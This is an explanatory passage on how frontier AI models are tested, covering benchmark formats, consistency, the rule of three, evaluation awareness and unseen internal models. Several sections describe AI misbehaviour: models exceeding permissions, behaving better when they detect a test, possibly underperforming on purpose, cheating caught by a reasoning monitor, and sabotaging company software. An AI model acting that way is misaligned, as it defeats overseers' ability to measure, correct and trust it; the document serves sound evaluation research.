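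OpenAI says it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. If so, the 100% score better describes what its customers get from GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which readers couldn't tell from the 100% score alone. That comparison is still imperfect, because deleting a model's reasoning may handicap some models more than others.

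A safety evaluator may need a third figure. It makes sense to give a model every tool that a determined user might give it when testing whether it could do something dangerous. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model built its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. Testers who want to know whether a model gives safe advice should use it as customers will.

This lesson from the symptom checker audits applies to frontier models almost unchanged. The adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score at every level of effort, but the gain ranged from 36 to 81 points. Testers therefore can't correct for the setup with a fixed adjustment, just as they couldn't for the forced choice of a letter in the ChatGPT Health dispute.

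A low score in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because people also fail for reasons of format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand how the question is worded. ARC Prize partly takes the view that a real ability should survive a change of format, since it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Even if the model has the ability, a low score may be good evidence that the product will fail people who use it in that format.

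### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers measured whether a model was right on a single try and whether it stayed right across repeated tries and variants.

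The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. They got at least one answer right in every family of questions, so they had the necessary skills but did not apply them every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

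Much of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure mostly shows what 97% accuracy means for someone who needs several right answers in a row, rather than a hidden weakness in the model.

The researchers also required that at least one of five models get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, and that the failure look absurd for such a capable system. Because this favored questions that models were likely to get wrong, the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. Watkins's chest pain cases likewise could not show how often Babylon's chatbot failed its users.

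The exam is a company-run study, since all its authors work for Google. But unlike Ada and Avey, Google did not win its own test. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no Google model came first, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader with 92.4%. The choice of questions may have worked slightly against Google, because two of the five models used to pick them were Google's and only one was OpenAI's.

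*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images of changing land, put 226 questions to each model three times. One can work out from its counts how much a model's score depends on whether it needs to be right once or every time:

| Model | Right at least once | Average single try | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 62% | 41% |
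| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 40% | 19% |

The strongest models were fairly consistent, but GPT-6 Luna was less so. Of the questions it answered correctly at least once, it got fewer than a third right every time. This matters for consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, which may not run on a company's best model.

Older symptom checkers were more consistent because a fixed question tree gives the same advice for the same answers. Most of the variation in their results came from the people typing in the cases. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, and a test that enters each prompt once, as the Mount Sinai team's did, can't separate the two sources of variation.

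When testing for dangerous abilities, evaluators should care most about whether a model ever succeeds, rather than how consistently it does. Someone trying to break into a computer system can ask a model a hundred times and use the one answer that works, whereas a patient with chest pain gets one answer and needs it to be right.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model passes every test for a serious failure, a formula called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

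If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a possible failure rate if this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
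|---|---|
| 15 (the emergencies in the 2015 audit) | 20% |
| 45 (all the cases in the 2015 audit) | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The approximation is a little too high for small samples. The exact figure for 15 tests is 18%, so a symptom checker that caught all 15 emergencies in the 2015 audit might still have missed nearly one in five in real life.

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question and only one answer in a million were dangerous, about 230 people a week would still get a dangerous answer.

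The same arithmetic applies to claims about how AI agents behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. With 100 independent cases, 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. With 1,000, the limit would be 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million such tasks.

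The tests also have to be independent, because related cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR (2026), for example, describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families. If a model passed all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its failure rate of 1.3% by counting tasks but 3.8% by counting families. The true bound would lie somewhere between, depending on how alike the tasks in a family are.

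Unlike symptom checker testers, evaluators of frontier models can automate much of the work. At one cent each, three million short conversations would cost $30,000. But another AI model would probably have to write the cases and grade the answers. Three million cases written that way might be variations on a few thousand ideas, and a grader that makes one mistake in 1,000 would produce far more false alarms than there are real failures.

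A stronger objection is that good testers look for faults deliberately, as Watkins did, rather than sampling at random. This is usually the best way to find a fault, and it can uncover in an afternoon a rare one that random tests would take years to hit. But when such a search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because nobody knows how the cases the testers tried compare with what users will do. The search shows only that these testers found no fault in the time they had.

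### Results that go out of date

A test result describes one version of a product. On the official ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's July post. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3%. A July report on what OpenAI's models could not do would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

Symptom checkers changed too, but their average triage accuracy barely moved in five years, so an old audit remained a rough guide. An old test of a frontier model is useful mostly as a minimum measure of its successor's abilities, because the successor will probably keep the abilities the test found. An old result on safe behaviour doesn't show that the successor will behave safely, because new training can change how a model behaves. TecStudio reports that users complained of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra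 in the same month that it reached 100%.

Testing every major version on cases the developer has not seen would help. ARC Prize keeps some of its games from the public, and Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their questions. Private cases reduce the risk of test contamination but don't remove it, because the company receives a copy of any case run on its servers. Babylon was able to count Watkins's sessions because they ran on its servers. Evaluators therefore need either a promise that the company will not keep or train on the cases, or a supply of new ones.

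Testing this often can be expensive. By ARC Prize's figures, the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in the table above cost about $359,000 in total. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

Human labor can also make testing expensive. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human, and timing two experts on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. Triage tests are much cheaper. Running 45 short conversations costs almost nothing, and once doctors have agreed on the answers, testers can reuse the answers for every version until the cases leak.

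New cases, however, make it harder to measure change. The Berlin team avoided this problem by reusing the 2015 vignettes. A tester who needs new cases can run both sets on the same model before retiring the old one, to see how much harder or easier the new set is. This adds to the cost, but without it a higher score could mean either a better model or an easier test.

### Models that notice the test

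A question tree cannot tell a tester from a patient, and neither can a program that calculates the probability of diseases. Developers could have added code to detect testers, but there is no sign that any did. A large language model may be able to detect a test from the wording of the prompt, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at this.

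Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models would secretly break rules or withhold information. Models did this less often when their reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness helped cause the better behaviour. A clean score on such a test may therefore overstate how well the model behaves in actual use.

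The opposite error is also possible, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance because it expects a high score to delay its release. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its 2025 release, it used an AI monitor to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The monitor also caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions added to METR's confidence.

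This evidence is useful, but it depends on the model's written reasoning matching its real reasons and on the company answering accurately. An outsider with an ordinary account usually has neither the full reasoning nor the company's answers, so outside testing is poorly suited to this problem.

The dispute over ChatGPT Health may also involve evaluation awareness. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the Mount Sinai prompt, with its lettered options and ban on clarifying questions, was unmistakably a test. Nobody has shown that this changed the answers. A model could give different advice in an exam simply because the task is different, without trying to impress the examiner.

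The most promising way to keep models from recognizing tests is to make the tests look more like ordinary use, for example by building them from real conversations with users' permission. Evaluators can also run the same case in an obvious and a disguised form and compare the results. If a model behaves the same in both, recognizing the test probably isn't affecting its score, at least for that kind of case. This comparison only works if the disguise does, and disguises will have to improve as models get better at detecting tests.

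### Tasks without an agreed answer

Testers of symptom checkers argued over their gold standards, but the right answer was clear in many cases, such as calling an ambulance for a suspected heart attack. Right answers were similarly easy to establish in tests of frontier models while the models were weaker than the people setting the questions, but this is getting harder as the models improve.

Some of the answers still marked wrong on older tests may be due to faulty questions or answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models tested on medical questions were marked wrong on the same 107. One question referred to a missing figure, and in another the text of the correct option was garbled. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No clinician has reviewed the full set, and some of the 107 may just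 be hard, but the key is worth rechecking wherever all twelve models agree on a different answer.

When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can show that the model is capable but cannot measure how capable. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how uncertain this made METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

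METR responded with longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. This undermines the measure, because human performance is a poor yardstick for models that exceed it.

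The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the estimated rate of improvement is more reliable than the estimate of any one model's ability.

Equal increases in the time a task takes people do not mean equal increases in its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

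Work that requires judgement is harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to do so. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI still lags on judgement, but they rest on the opinions of a few experts. The three GPs in the Healthily study could not agree on which patients were urgent, and there is no reason to expect AI researchers to agree more on which research ideas are good.

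This is a difference of degree, and frontier AI can still be measured. Evaluators can check whether computer code runs, and a proof-checking program can verify a mathematical proof that no human has read. These answers are more certain than any in medicine. Answers are harder to verify in the areas that matter most for decisions about risk, such as whether a model can plan research or would hide a mistake.

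### Models that outsiders never see

A test of a public product can't show what an unreleased model does inside the company that built it. Months before its release, or even if it is never released, such a model could introduce faults into the company's software, weaken the company's security or speed up the development of more powerful models.

Outsiders can try to estimate what an internal model can do from the trend in public ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company's best internal model is six months ahead of the public ones, the internal model's horizon would be 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long, or about 86 hours instead of 27. But the six-month lead is an assumption, since companies rarely say how far ahead they are. The calculation also assumes that internal progress follows the public trend, which outsiders can't check.

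A long time horizon on a benchmark may also overstate what a model can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert scores from one index into METR's measure, and real research tasks are messier than test tasks. Still, with a difference this large, a benchmark result of 86 hours does not show that a model can work unsupervised for two weeks.

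Both companies chose what to measure and publish, so their internal figures have the same weakness as any company-run study. The figures are also averages for ordinary work, so a company could have an accurate average and still miss the few cases in which a model did something dangerous.

For those cases, the most useful evidence would come from an evaluator reviewing a random sample of the internal work the company's AI agents did each week, much as an independent clinician might review real conversations with a symptom checker. This would avoid most of the problem of artificial formats, and a model could not easily behave better for the test because the sample would come from its normal work. By the rule of three, a review of 3,000 independent tasks that found no serious incident would still be consistent with a rate as high as one in 1,000, which could mean many incidents a day at a company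 whose agents complete millions of tasks.
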